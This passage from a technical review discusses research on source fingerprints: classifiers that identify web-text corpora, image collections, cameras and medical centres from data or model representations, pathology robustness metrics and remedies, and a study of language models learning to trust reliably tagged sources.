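*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compares seven text corpora for training language models. All seven come from Common Crawl. Their makers extracted text from web pages, filtered it by language and by rules of thumb for quality, and removed duplicates. Some then used a trained model to select better text.

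The classifier was a transformer with 160 million parameters, already trained to predict text. Mansour and Heckel trained it further on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb went through similar filtering, yet the classifier named the right one 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When it had to choose only between C4 and FineWeb, it scored 87.4%. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63% on the same choice, with 50 texts from each corpus. That is well below the classifier's score, though two people are a small sample.

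Formatting explains a good part of the result. The corpus DCLM-Baseline was recognisable at least 97% of the time against any other, and its text extractor very often put blank lines between sentences. For C4 and FineWeb, Mansour and Heckel removed or changed one kind of clue at a time:

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, same structure | 83.2% |
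| Rewritten freely | 79.5% |
| Line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

A language model rewrote the texts. Changing the words alone lowered the classifier's accuracy a little, and removing the layout lowered it more, but no single change brought it down to the 50% expected from guessing.

More text also helps, as expected if evidence about the source accumulates. When Mansour and Heckel joined several documents from one corpus into a text of 2,048 tokens, accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb rose to 95.2%. That was about ten percentage points higher than for single documents of nearly the same length, probably because several documents provide more independent clues than one long document.

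A classifier can beat chance at naming the corpus even when two corpora differ only in their proportions of each type of text. Suppose corpus X is 70% news and 30% forum posts, and corpus Y is the reverse. The best classifier assigns all news to X and all forum posts to Y, and is right 70% of the time. It recognises the type of text and guesses the corpus from that, since nothing distinguishes a news article in X from one in Y.

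When a classifier succeeds, differences in topic are therefore an obvious possible explanation. Suh and Chang (2026) tested this explanation in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, using collections of conversations with chatbots. They hid the chatbots' replies and deleted telltale marks such as placeholders for names. A linear classifier on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, still identified which of seven collections a conversation came from 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. For three pairs of collections, they also selected subsets that matched in topic, what the user wanted, how the user followed up and length. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%. Because the subsets were matched by category, they could still differ within a topic.

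### Fingerprints in what models write

A model that imitates its training corpus well should reproduce the features that identify that corpus. Mansour and Heckel tested this with three public language models, each trained on a different one of the seven corpora. They prompted each model with a single token and collected 8,192 texts from it. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the right corpus for 89.2% of these texts, compared with 89.8% of texts from the corpora themselves.

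The fingerprint was also detectable after instruction fine-tuning, though less clearly. Accuracy in choosing between two corpora was 99.0% on original texts, 97.4% on texts from the base models and 89.1% on texts from their instruction-tuned versions.

Models also have fingerprints that don't come from their data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three models of the same size on the same data and changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. A classifier still identified the right model for 46.1% of their texts, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With three models of different sizes, again trained on the same data, it scored 55.6%.

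Mansour and Heckel's classifier was not trained on any model-written text, so it could not have learned the quirks of particular models. When they trained one on generated text instead, it scored 95.6%, higher than on the originals, and they suggest that each model had added its own fingerprint. Zeng and colleagues report 77.6% accuracy in classifying images from generators trained on YFCC, CC and DataComp, but their classifier was trained on generated images, so some of that score could come from differences between the generators rather than the collections.

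Fingerprints can also give a rough estimate of the mix of data a model was trained on. Mansour and Heckel sampled texts from two models whose training mixtures were public. A classifier assigned each source a share close to the true one, except that it confused C4 with other web text. For a model trained on books, code, web text and Wikipedia, the classifier correctly assigned almost nothing to scientific papers or the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

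Mansour and Heckel's evidence about undisclosed data is weaker. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two chatbots from 2024, answered one popular set of prompts so similarly that the small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time. Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek-V3's developers trained it on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. To test this, they trained another model on 30,000 such answers, and a stronger classifier's accuracy in telling it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. Training on GPT-4o's answers could therefore produce the similarity, but the test doesn't rule out other causes.

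A model trained on a single corpus doesn't need to represent its source internally to reproduce the corpus's fingerprint, because it has no other corpus to distinguish it from and can just write as it learned to write. The mixed models are more relevant to whether networks represent sources. They wrote code in some texts and encyclopedia articles in others, in about the right proportions, which is consistent with a predictor that infers its source as it writes. But the classifier gave each text one label even if the text drifted between sources, and outputs alone can't show how the activations store information.

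### Is the classifier recognising content or file size?

Researchers resize photographs to a standard size before feeding them to an image network. Liu and He reasoned that their classifier therefore could not directly exploit differences in resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it could do so indirectly, because resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. Original sizes differ a lot between the collections. DataComp dominates among images about 100 pixels across, while CC is the most common at about 640 pixels.

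Saleknia and Sabokrou made artificial textures with no recognisable content at these two sizes, and gave them to three classifiers trained on the real photographs. The classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 small textures to DataComp, and between 493 and 571 of the 1,000 large ones to CC. In another test, they shrank every photograph to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to the usual 224. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Finally, they shrank each photograph, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original, leaving only what resizing had destroyed. Classifiers trained on these remainders scored 88–89%, better than on the photographs.

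The texture test is the most convincing, since it is hard to see what besides size the classifiers could have used to sort the textures. It shows that the classifiers respond to size, but not how much of their accuracy on real photographs depends on it. The other two tests are harder to interpret. Shrinking to 112 pixels removes real detail along with the traces of resizing, and the remainders contain the edges and fine texture of the photographed objects.

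However, the classifiers probably use both size and content. Liu and He's network still reached 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which should weaken any trace of the original size, though the network had a hundred times as many training images as the classifiers in the 2026 study. Zeng and colleagues got 66.1% from captions, which can hardly carry any trace of resizing. The 2026 paper's claim that resolution is the primary cue goes further than its experiments support.

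Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training on dataset labels. They take features from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images, compress them to 20 numbers per image, and let a standard algorithm (k-means) sort the images into as many clusters as there are datasets. The labels come in only at the end, to score the result:

accuracy = max_π (1/N) Σ_i 1[c_i = π(ĉ_i)].

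Here N is the number of images, c_i is the dataset of image i, ĉ_i is its cluster, and π pairs each cluster with one dataset. The term 1[…] is 1 if the image's dataset is the one paired with its cluster and 0 otherwise, so the formula uses the pairing with the most matches.

This clustering scored 47.0% on YFCC, CC and DataComp. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same DINOv2 features scored 66.9%, and retraining the last part of DINOv2 raised that to 85.7%. The clustering works when the groups differ clearly in content, and it scored 81.8% on a benchmark of ten kinds of object. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the three collections differ in content far less than the classifiers' scores suggest.

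That conclusion depends on what clustering can detect. K-means groups images by whatever varies most among them. If they vary most in whether they show people, products or landscapes, and every collection contains all three, the clusters will mix images from different collections. Clustering would then miss a smaller but consistent difference between collections, even a difference in content.

In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou used an image-enlarging model to make sharper copies of DataComp images with the same content, then tried to tell the copies from the originals. A linear classifier on the DINOv2 features was right 76.6% of the time, while clustering was right 50.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This suits their aim of a measure that ignores resolution, but it is a weakness when testing whether provenance is decodable, because the features contained information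 that clustering did not find.

Resolution is also part of an image's provenance, because it reflects how the file was collected and stored. It is a confound for claims that a network recognises a collection by its subject matter, or would still recognise it if the files were resized.

### When only a linear layer learns the labels

Training on dataset labels rewards a network for finding any difference between the datasets. To test what a network learns without that reward, Liu and He trained a linear probe to name the dataset using features from a frozen network that had learned to fill in missing parts of unlabelled images. The probe reached 76.2% accuracy when the network had learned from ImageNet alone and 78.4% when it had learned from the three collections without labels. A network of the same design reached 82.9% when all its layers were trained on the dataset labels.

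So a linear classifier could do most of what the labelled network did, using features learned for another purpose. Those features may include traces of resizing. Liu and He give no score for an untrained network on this task, so it is hard to say how much the earlier training contributed.

The same check on web text gave the opposite result. Mansour and Heckel froze their 160-million-parameter model and trained only the last layer to distinguish C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. It scored 33.2%, no better than guessing. When they trained all the weights, the model reached 74.8%. A copy that started from random weights reached 71.6%, so almost everything the model learned about the corpora came from the labels.

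A score exactly at chance is a little odd, given that word counts alone distinguish C4 from FineWeb 63.5% of the time. The probe may be at fault, since it used only the end of a small network. Suh and Chang had more success with frozen language models, and even one with 500 million parameters gave 69.7% on three chat collections. But they searched for the best layer and the best way to combine tokens, and their collections differ more in origin than three filtered copies of the web. We can't tell from these experiments which of the differences matters.

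Training on dataset labels also produces different features from other kinds of training. Liu and He froze the features of a network trained to name the three collections, and a linear layer using them recognised objects with 27.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 68.0% with features from a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, and 6.7% with random weights. A classifier's success at naming its dataset is therefore good evidence that the inputs differ, but poor evidence about the activations of networks trained for other tasks. Training a network to find pneumonia in X-rays, for example, does not directly reward it for naming the hospital, so only a test of that network can show whether its activations separate hospitals.

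## Probes of image networks for cameras and hospitals

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other programs use to classify the picture or search for similar ones. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether these numbers contain information about which camera took a photograph and how software later processed it. They froze 47 trained encoders, none of which had been trained to identify cameras or file formats. Supervised encoders had learned to name objects in labelled photographs, self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, and vision-language encoders such as CLIP had learned to match images with captions.

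### Compression, resizing and camera model

To study processing, Ramos and colleagues saved each training image at one of six JPEG compression settings and trained a linear probe to predict the setting. They did the same with three levels of sharpening, three sizes and four interpolation methods (ways of filling in pixels when an image is resized). Because they chose each setting at random, the subject of a photograph could not help the probe predict it.

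Nobody can reassign a photograph's camera at random, so the researchers used different controls here. They collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera records, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. They also masked the central 95% of every picture, which prevented the encoders from recognising its content. Probes scored higher without the mask, probably because people photograph different things with different cameras.

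| | Vision-language | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, sharpening, resizing (guessing: 17%, 33%, 33%) | Best, with some above 80% on all three | High for many, mostly of the ConvNeXt design | Generally worst |
| Camera maker (guessing: 11%) | All above 20%, some above 30% | Some below 20% | None above 30% |
| Effect of processing on object recognition | Largest | Large for some, mostly ConvNeXt | Smallest |

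The interpolation method was the hardest to decode, though the best encoders still did far better than the 25% expected from guessing. The three types of encoder differed less on camera properties than on processing, and self-supervised encoders were the best at a few camera properties. All 47 encoders were trained, so we can't tell from this study how much a probe would recover from an encoder with random weights.

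The second measurement was how much these traces distort the recognition of content. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, giving it the most common label among the training images with the most similar representations. For a heavily compressed test photograph of a dog, one arrangement has heavily compressed training photographs of dogs and lightly compressed photographs of everything else. The opposite arrangement has lightly compressed dogs and heavily compressed photographs of everything else. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well in both.

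Many encoders did not. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation hardly mattered. But when the researchers assigned the settings to training images at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all images had the same setting. So a trace that is easy to decode can do little harm unless it correlates with the content.

The researchers also ran a more natural test, which didn't require building a special training set for each test image. They photographed 730 scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then took one photograph and used each encoder's representations to find the other photograph of the same scene among a set of candidates. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. Some encoders that were otherwise almost always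 right fell below 85% accuracy, and vision-language encoders had the largest drops.

These experiments changed the images, not the activations, so they show that the traces affect recognition, but they do not show which activations carry them. Ramos and colleagues suspect that self-supervised encoders hold weaker traces because their training randomly distorts colours and shapes.

### Hospitals in tissue images

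In pathology, the same problem can affect a diagnosis. Laboratories cut tissue samples into thin slices, stain them and scan them, each a little differently. *Pathology foundation models* are networks trained on large collections of such scans, mostly without labels. To detect a tumour, for example, researchers usually freeze the network and train a small classifier on its representations.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these networks on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Linear probes named the centre correctly for 93–99% of patches, but the cancer type for only 69–83%. Some patches may show too little to identify the cancer, so the two scores are not a fair contest.

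High accuracy for the centre doesn't show how much the centre matters compared with the disease. For that, de Jong and colleagues introduced the *Robustness Index*. For each patch, they found the k = 50 patches with the most similar representations, and computed

R_k = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. Take a single patch with ten neighbours, using invented counts:

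| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same cancer type | 3 | 2 |
| Other cancer type | 4 | 1 |

Five neighbours share the patch's cancer type and seven share its centre, so the index is 5/7, or 0.71. Of the ten networks, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A score of 1 is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that produced random noise would also score about 1 on this dataset. Two patches picked at random share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre 21% of the time. The score for noise would change with the mix of cancer types and centres. With two equally common cancer types and ten equally common centres, it would be 5.

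The errors are more direct evidence of harm. de Jong and colleagues took patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had confused between breast and colon cancer, and examined the neighbours that caused each error. If the centre had played no role, about a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. A logistic classifier could in principle ignore the activations that carry information about the centre, but it was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of their centre.

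### PathoROB and the robustness margin

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the test to 20 networks, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Their benchmark, PathoROB, uses a revised index that drops the neighbours that share both the class and the centre, or neither, because such neighbours can't show which of the two matters more:

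RI = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. In the example above, the revised index is 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33. Ten more neighbours with the same cancer type and centre would raise the old index to 15/17, or 0.88, and leave the revised index unchanged. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, so its scores are not comparable with those of the old index.

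None of the 20 networks was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, with a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of PathoROB's creators work, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. Networks that had also learned from text reports were among the most robust, which is a little surprising given how strongly CLIP and its relatives encode cameras. But the pathology networks also differ in data and size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of text.

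In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (July 2026), Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens pointed out that the revised index can silently skip most of the data. A patch counts only if at least one of its k neighbours is of type SO or OS. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from breast-cancer patients, only 10–46% of patches met this condition, depending on the network. Two networks could therefore be scored on different patches.

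Their alternative compares distances. For each patch, they find the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, however far away, and average the distances in each group:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If the averages are 0.2 for SO and 0.3 for OS, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means that tissue of the same kind from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital.

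On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 networks had a positive median margin. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest, at 0.20, and Hibou-L had the lowest, at −0.44. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or less, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L. Medians were mostly higher on two other datasets, but the worst tenth of patches still had a negative average margin for every network. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on both of the other datasets. One of those comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the only collection Midnight-12k was trained on, which may have helped it there.

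Grisi and colleagues exclude patches from the same slide when they rank neighbours. Otherwise, a network could match two patches by recognising their slide, which would look like recognising their hospital. de Jong and colleagues describe no such rule, so their figures may be somewhat inflated. But Grisi and colleagues, whose study is newer, still recovered the centre with 91–100% accuracy and distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93–99% accuracy.

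Nearly all of the networks encode both the disease and the centre almost perfectly, and they differ mainly in which of the two affects the distances more. Networks from which the centre was slightly easier to decode tended to have lower median margins, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The older index followed the same pattern, so the new margin adds little for ranking networks. Its main use is to find the patches on which a good network is vulnerable.

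The study also included a version of DINOv2 trained on everyday photographs. It was slightly worse than the pathology networks at separating tumours from normal tissue (92%), but its median margin of 0.05 was higher than that of 11 pathology networks. Training on tissue images can evidently strengthen the centre signal as well as the biological signal.

### Right in one hospital for the wrong reason

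If every tumour patch in a training set comes from hospital A and every normal patch from hospital B, a classifier can fit the data perfectly by recognising either the tumour or the hospital. Both solutions also get perfect test scores if the test patches are split the same way. They differ only on patches that break the pattern, such as a tumour patch from hospital B, which a classifier that recognises the hospital would label normal.

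In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment with Camelyon patches from two Dutch hospitals. They trained linear probes to detect tumours from frozen representations of 6,400 patches. In the balanced version, each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. In the most biased version, all 3,200 normal patches came from Radboud and all 3,200 tumour patches came from Utrecht. In the test set, all tumour patches came from Radboud and all normal patches came from Utrecht.

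Probes on the standard pathology networks detected tumours well after balanced training, so the networks contained information about tumours. After fully biased training, the probes relied on the hospital instead. Their AUROC fell to nearly zero, meaning they ranked almost every normal patch above almost every tumour patch, as a classifier of hospitals would.

Real training sets are rarely this lopsided, but a weaker link between hospital and diagnosis can still cause errors. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Grisi and colleagues trained probes while gradually strengthening the link between centre and diagnosis. Networks with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were weaker (0.64 to 0.85) for centres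 absent from training, where accuracy also depends on how well the probe transfers to unfamiliar images.

### Removing the centre signal

The oldest remedy is to adjust the colours of each image to a common standard. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this improved the biased probes but did not fully fix them. Kömen and colleagues also corrected the representations after the network had produced them, which again reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

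Recent work retrains part of the network instead. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026, from the company Waiv) applied one fine-tuning method to ten networks and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

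The paper reports "no observed trade-off", which holds for the averages but not for every network. H0-mini got worse on a set of patch-level tasks, and GenBio-PathFM lost a negligible 0.002 in gene prediction. The original Phikon's index on Camelyon rose from 0.01 to only 0.24.

Waiv has not published its method, so others can't check or repeat the fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), from November, describes an open alternative. It uses a public dataset in which researchers stained slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners. Training shows the network a patch i under one combination of stain and scanner, and 900 candidate patches under another. The network has to find the same piece of tissue among them. Leaving out some weights for similar tissue, the loss is

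loss = −log [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)],

where s_ij is the similarity between patch i under the first combination and patch j under the second, and τ = 0.07. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so neither can help the network to pick the right patch. Only small added modules, under 5% of the network's size, change during training.

The method raised the index for all seven networks that the researchers tried. Waiv had fine-tuned five of the same networks, with similar results:

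| Network | Index before | After Waiv's method | After the open method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The open method also improved average gene prediction and slide classification for every network. But on patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the share of neighbours with the correct class fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for every network. For several networks, the confidence of classifiers built on the new representations also matched their accuracy less well than before. The researchers used PathoROB itself to decide when to stop training, so the gains in the index are probably slightly inflated. They did not use the other benchmarks to make that decision.

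A classifier can still decode the centre from a model's representations when the index is high. In the study by Grisi and colleagues, GenBio-PathFM had the highest index on Camelyon, 0.84, but a simple classifier still identified the centre from its representations with 93% accuracy. Fine-tuning that makes disease the most prominent feature of the representation may leave the hospital recoverable from less prominent features, where a classifier trained on biased data could still find it.

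In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter on heavily distorted images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information, but say only that the features "may" be more robust.

Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe groups of patches in words, with instructions to mention cell shapes and tissue structure but not colour or brightness. A second model turned the descriptions into numbers. A linear probe using these numbers correctly identified the hospital for 62% of the Camelyon patches, compared with 50% for guessing and over 99.8% with the pathology networks. Tumour detection on Camelyon did not get worse in the fully reversed test. When the researchers told Gemini to describe the staining as well, the hospital became much easier to predict, which supports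 their view that the text acts as a filter.

Describing images in words also loses useful detail. On lung-cancer images, some pathology networks were more accurate than the text method when the training and test patches came from the same hospitals, though the text method did better on new hospitals. The text method also depends heavily on the model that writes the descriptions. Its accuracy in one tumour test was 0.91 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.74 with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash.

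### Hospitals also have different patients

So far, the hospital has counted as a nuisance. But hospitals treat different people, and part of what a centre probe detects may be real biology. Suppose that 60% of the patches from a specialist cancer hospital A contain tumour, against 10% at a screening clinic B. Suppose also that A's scanner shifts every representation by a vector s, and that the presence of tumour shifts it by t. The difference between the two hospitals' average representations is then

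μ_A − μ_B = s + (0.6 − 0.1) t = s + 0.5 t.

The direction found by a difference-of-means probe for the hospital would partly represent tumours, so deleting it from the representations would remove some of the information that the network is supposed to provide.

Balancing the data, as PathoROB does, makes the tumour rates equal and removes the second term, but patients could still differ in age, ancestry or the stage of their disease. de Jong and colleagues doubt that anybody can cleanly remove the centre's influence afterwards, because medical properties such as cancer risk probably vary between centres. A hospital might also want to keep some of the signal, for example to notice when images start arriving from an unfamiliar scanner.

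Scanning the same tissue on several machines avoids the problem, because only the scanner changes. (Different stains require neighbouring slices, which don't contain exactly the same cells.) Fine-tuning a network on such pairs teaches it to ignore the equipment without directly training it to ignore differences between patients. This kind of training greatly improved the index on hospitals left out of the training data, which suggests that much of the centre signal in PathoROB comes from staining and scanning.

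Filiot and colleagues found a more specific sign of this in Phikon-v2. Three of the five Camelyon centres used the same scanner model, and their patches formed a single cluster in the network's representations. The other two centres each used a different scanner and formed separate clusters. If differences between patients were the main cause, there would be no obvious reason for the clusters to match the scanners. However, all five centres are Dutch and all the images show lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients, so differences between patients were less likely to appear than they would be between, say, a rural clinic and a specialist hospital abroad.

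## Experiments that change what a source predicts during training

The camera and hospital studies mostly examined networks that others had already trained. They show that traces of the source survive in the activations, but not why. A network might keep a trace of the camera because it passes along whatever is in the pixels, or because the camera helped it predict labels during training. One way to find out why is to change how well the source predicts the label, train again, and compare the results.

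### Compression settings tied to image classes

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, an August study by several of the researchers behind the camera measurements, did this with JPEG compression. They began by measuring how closely compression and content go together in ordinary training data, using Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1))].

Here n is the number of images, r the number of compression settings, c the number of image classes, and χ² the usual statistic for how far the counts depart from independence. V is 0 if setting and class are unrelated, and 1 if the class fixes the setting. V was 0.047 for the standard ImageNet collection, with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000. For all four network designs compared, the networks trained on the larger version encoded more about processing and cameras. But the two collections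 also differ in size and variety, so this result only hints that the stronger link between setting and class explains the difference.

The controlled experiment used 22 compression settings, which combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour. Each of the 1,000 classes was randomly assigned one setting, and every training image was then recompressed. With probability p, an image received the setting of its class. Otherwise it received one of the 22 at random. At p = 0, the setting is unrelated to the image's content. At p = 1, every photograph of a beagle has the same setting, but about 45 other classes share it, so the network still needs the image's content to identify the beagle.

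They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data and then used a linear probe to identify which of six compression settings a new image had. At p = 0 the probe's accuracy was close to the 17% expected from guessing. The probe did better on a network trained on the original images, and its accuracy rose as p increased.

The network also came to depend on compression. Stojnić and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test from the camera study, in which training images of the correct class either share the test image's compression or differ from it. The gap in accuracy between these two cases widened as the tie between class and compression strengthened. With a strong tie, the network recognised objects less well in the original test images but better in test images recompressed with the settings paired with their classes in training, as one would expect if it used compression as a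 shortcut.

More surprisingly, the probes also became better at identifying how much an image had been resized, which company made the camera, and the width of the lens opening (aperture), although the researchers had not tied these properties to the classes. The network had apparently learned to keep fine pixel-level detail in general, including traces of these properties. The main results held for two vision transformers, and when the researchers tied classes to one of 13 image sizes instead of a compression setting.

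A network can pick up the trace without the tie. In the networks probed layer by layer, compression was easy to decode after the second of the five blocks. It then faded in the deeper blocks of the network trained on the original images, but kept getting clearer in the network trained with a strong tie. Training therefore had more effect on whether the network discarded the trace than on whether early layers picked it up, and a probe of an early layer would have missed most of the difference.

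Because the researchers assigned the settings at random, the comparison between values of p is good evidence that the tie causes the sensitivity. The near-chance result at p = 0 is harder to interpret because each class in that version contains images with all 22 settings, which may teach a network to ignore compression. Another of their experiments fits this reading. They trained a network on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with one high-quality setting, and probes still identified compression 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time (guessing would give 17% and 33%). They suggest that the generator reproduces traces that went with certain content in its own training data. It is also possible that the network never learned to ignore compression, because all its training images were saved with the same setting.

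### Camera settings in captioned photographs

Nobody can reassign a photograph's camera afterwards, so for cameras the researchers selected images instead. They used about 40 million photographs with camera records from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web, and had an algorithm sort the captions into 6,238 topics. Camera settings clearly vary with topic. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then built three subsets of 6.4 million images each. In this table, a camera label is a combination of maker, aperture, exposure time and light sensitivity:

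| Subset | How the researchers chose images | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each camera label, only images from its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | At random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | The same number of images from every topic within a camera label | 0.166 |

They trained networks on each subset to match images with captions, as CLIP does, then repeated the test of finding a second photograph of the same scene taken with a different type of camera. Camera type consistently interfered more with this test for networks trained on the stronger subset, and tended to interfere less for those trained on the weaker subset. Object recognition was best with the weaker subset and worst with the stronger one.

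The probe results were less conclusive. Camera properties did not become steadily easier to decode as the correlation rose. Stojnić and colleagues argue that distraction is the signal that matters. That is reasonable for judging whether the network relies on the camera, but the causal claim about *decodability* then rests mainly on the compression experiment. The three subsets also contain different photographs. Topics common in one were mostly common in the others, but choosing 40 topics per camera label could still have changed what the network learned in ways unrelated to cameras.

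### Weakening the traces

The camera study had suggested that self-supervised encoders hold weaker traces because their training randomly distorts images. Stojnić and colleagues tested this by adding random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion to a ResNet-50's training. Blurring alone reduced the network's sensitivity to processing but hardly affected its sensitivity to cameras. Using all three together reduced both.

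Their other remedy works on a finished network. They add a linear layer f that transforms its representations, and train it against a linear classifier h that tries to read the compression setting from the result. The two take turns. While f stays fixed, h learns to predict the setting. Then h stays fixed, and f learns to

- stay close to the original representation,
- push apart images that share a compression setting, and
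- make h's predictions as uncertain as possible.

These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet:

| | No remedy | Distorted training images | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for compression (guessing: 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe for resizing (guessing: 33%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Probe for camera maker (guessing: 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
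| Effect of compression on recognition (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of camera type on matching scenes (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Object recognition | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The added layer was trained only on compression labels, yet it also weakened the traces of resizing and camera maker. Recognition held steady or improved slightly for the released models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, but this ResNet-50 lost 1.7 points with both remedies, although the paper says they do not sacrifice performance. Distorting the training images improved the ResNet-50's recognition of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

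With both remedies, compression had almost no effect on recognition but was still decodable well above chance. The layer is unlikely to do much better, because another linear map can undo a linear layer that doesn't completely collapse any directions. In principle, a probe could then still recover everything it could before. The layer can make a trace fainter, and so harder for a probe to learn, without removing it.

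### Learning which tag to believe

Some sources of text are right more often than others. A model that learns which sources are reliable might absorb new statements from them more readily, even if nobody tells it to. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, an early study in this field that first circulated in 2023.

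They took 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. Two kinds of text then went into the fine-tuning data of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. Definitions linked an alias to a name, in the form "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag. Questions and answers gave facts about the alias, for instance that xyz was a queen. The experiment had two stages:

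1. In the first, the model saw definitions and questions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. If the second tag said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.
2. In the second, the model saw only definitions, for new people and new aliases. A third carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a new tag that the model had never seen. There were no questions to reward the model for treating them differently.

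Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held over 20 repetitions with new aliases and tags. Since both tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage. The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted agreement. When the tags did not predict agreement, they had no effect. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model followed them even when they were wrong, absorbing false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

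One result complicates the idea that the model learned to trust a source. The model answered direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" better when the definition had carried the new tag than when it had carried the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this. The model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain the difference between the new tag and the reliable one. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

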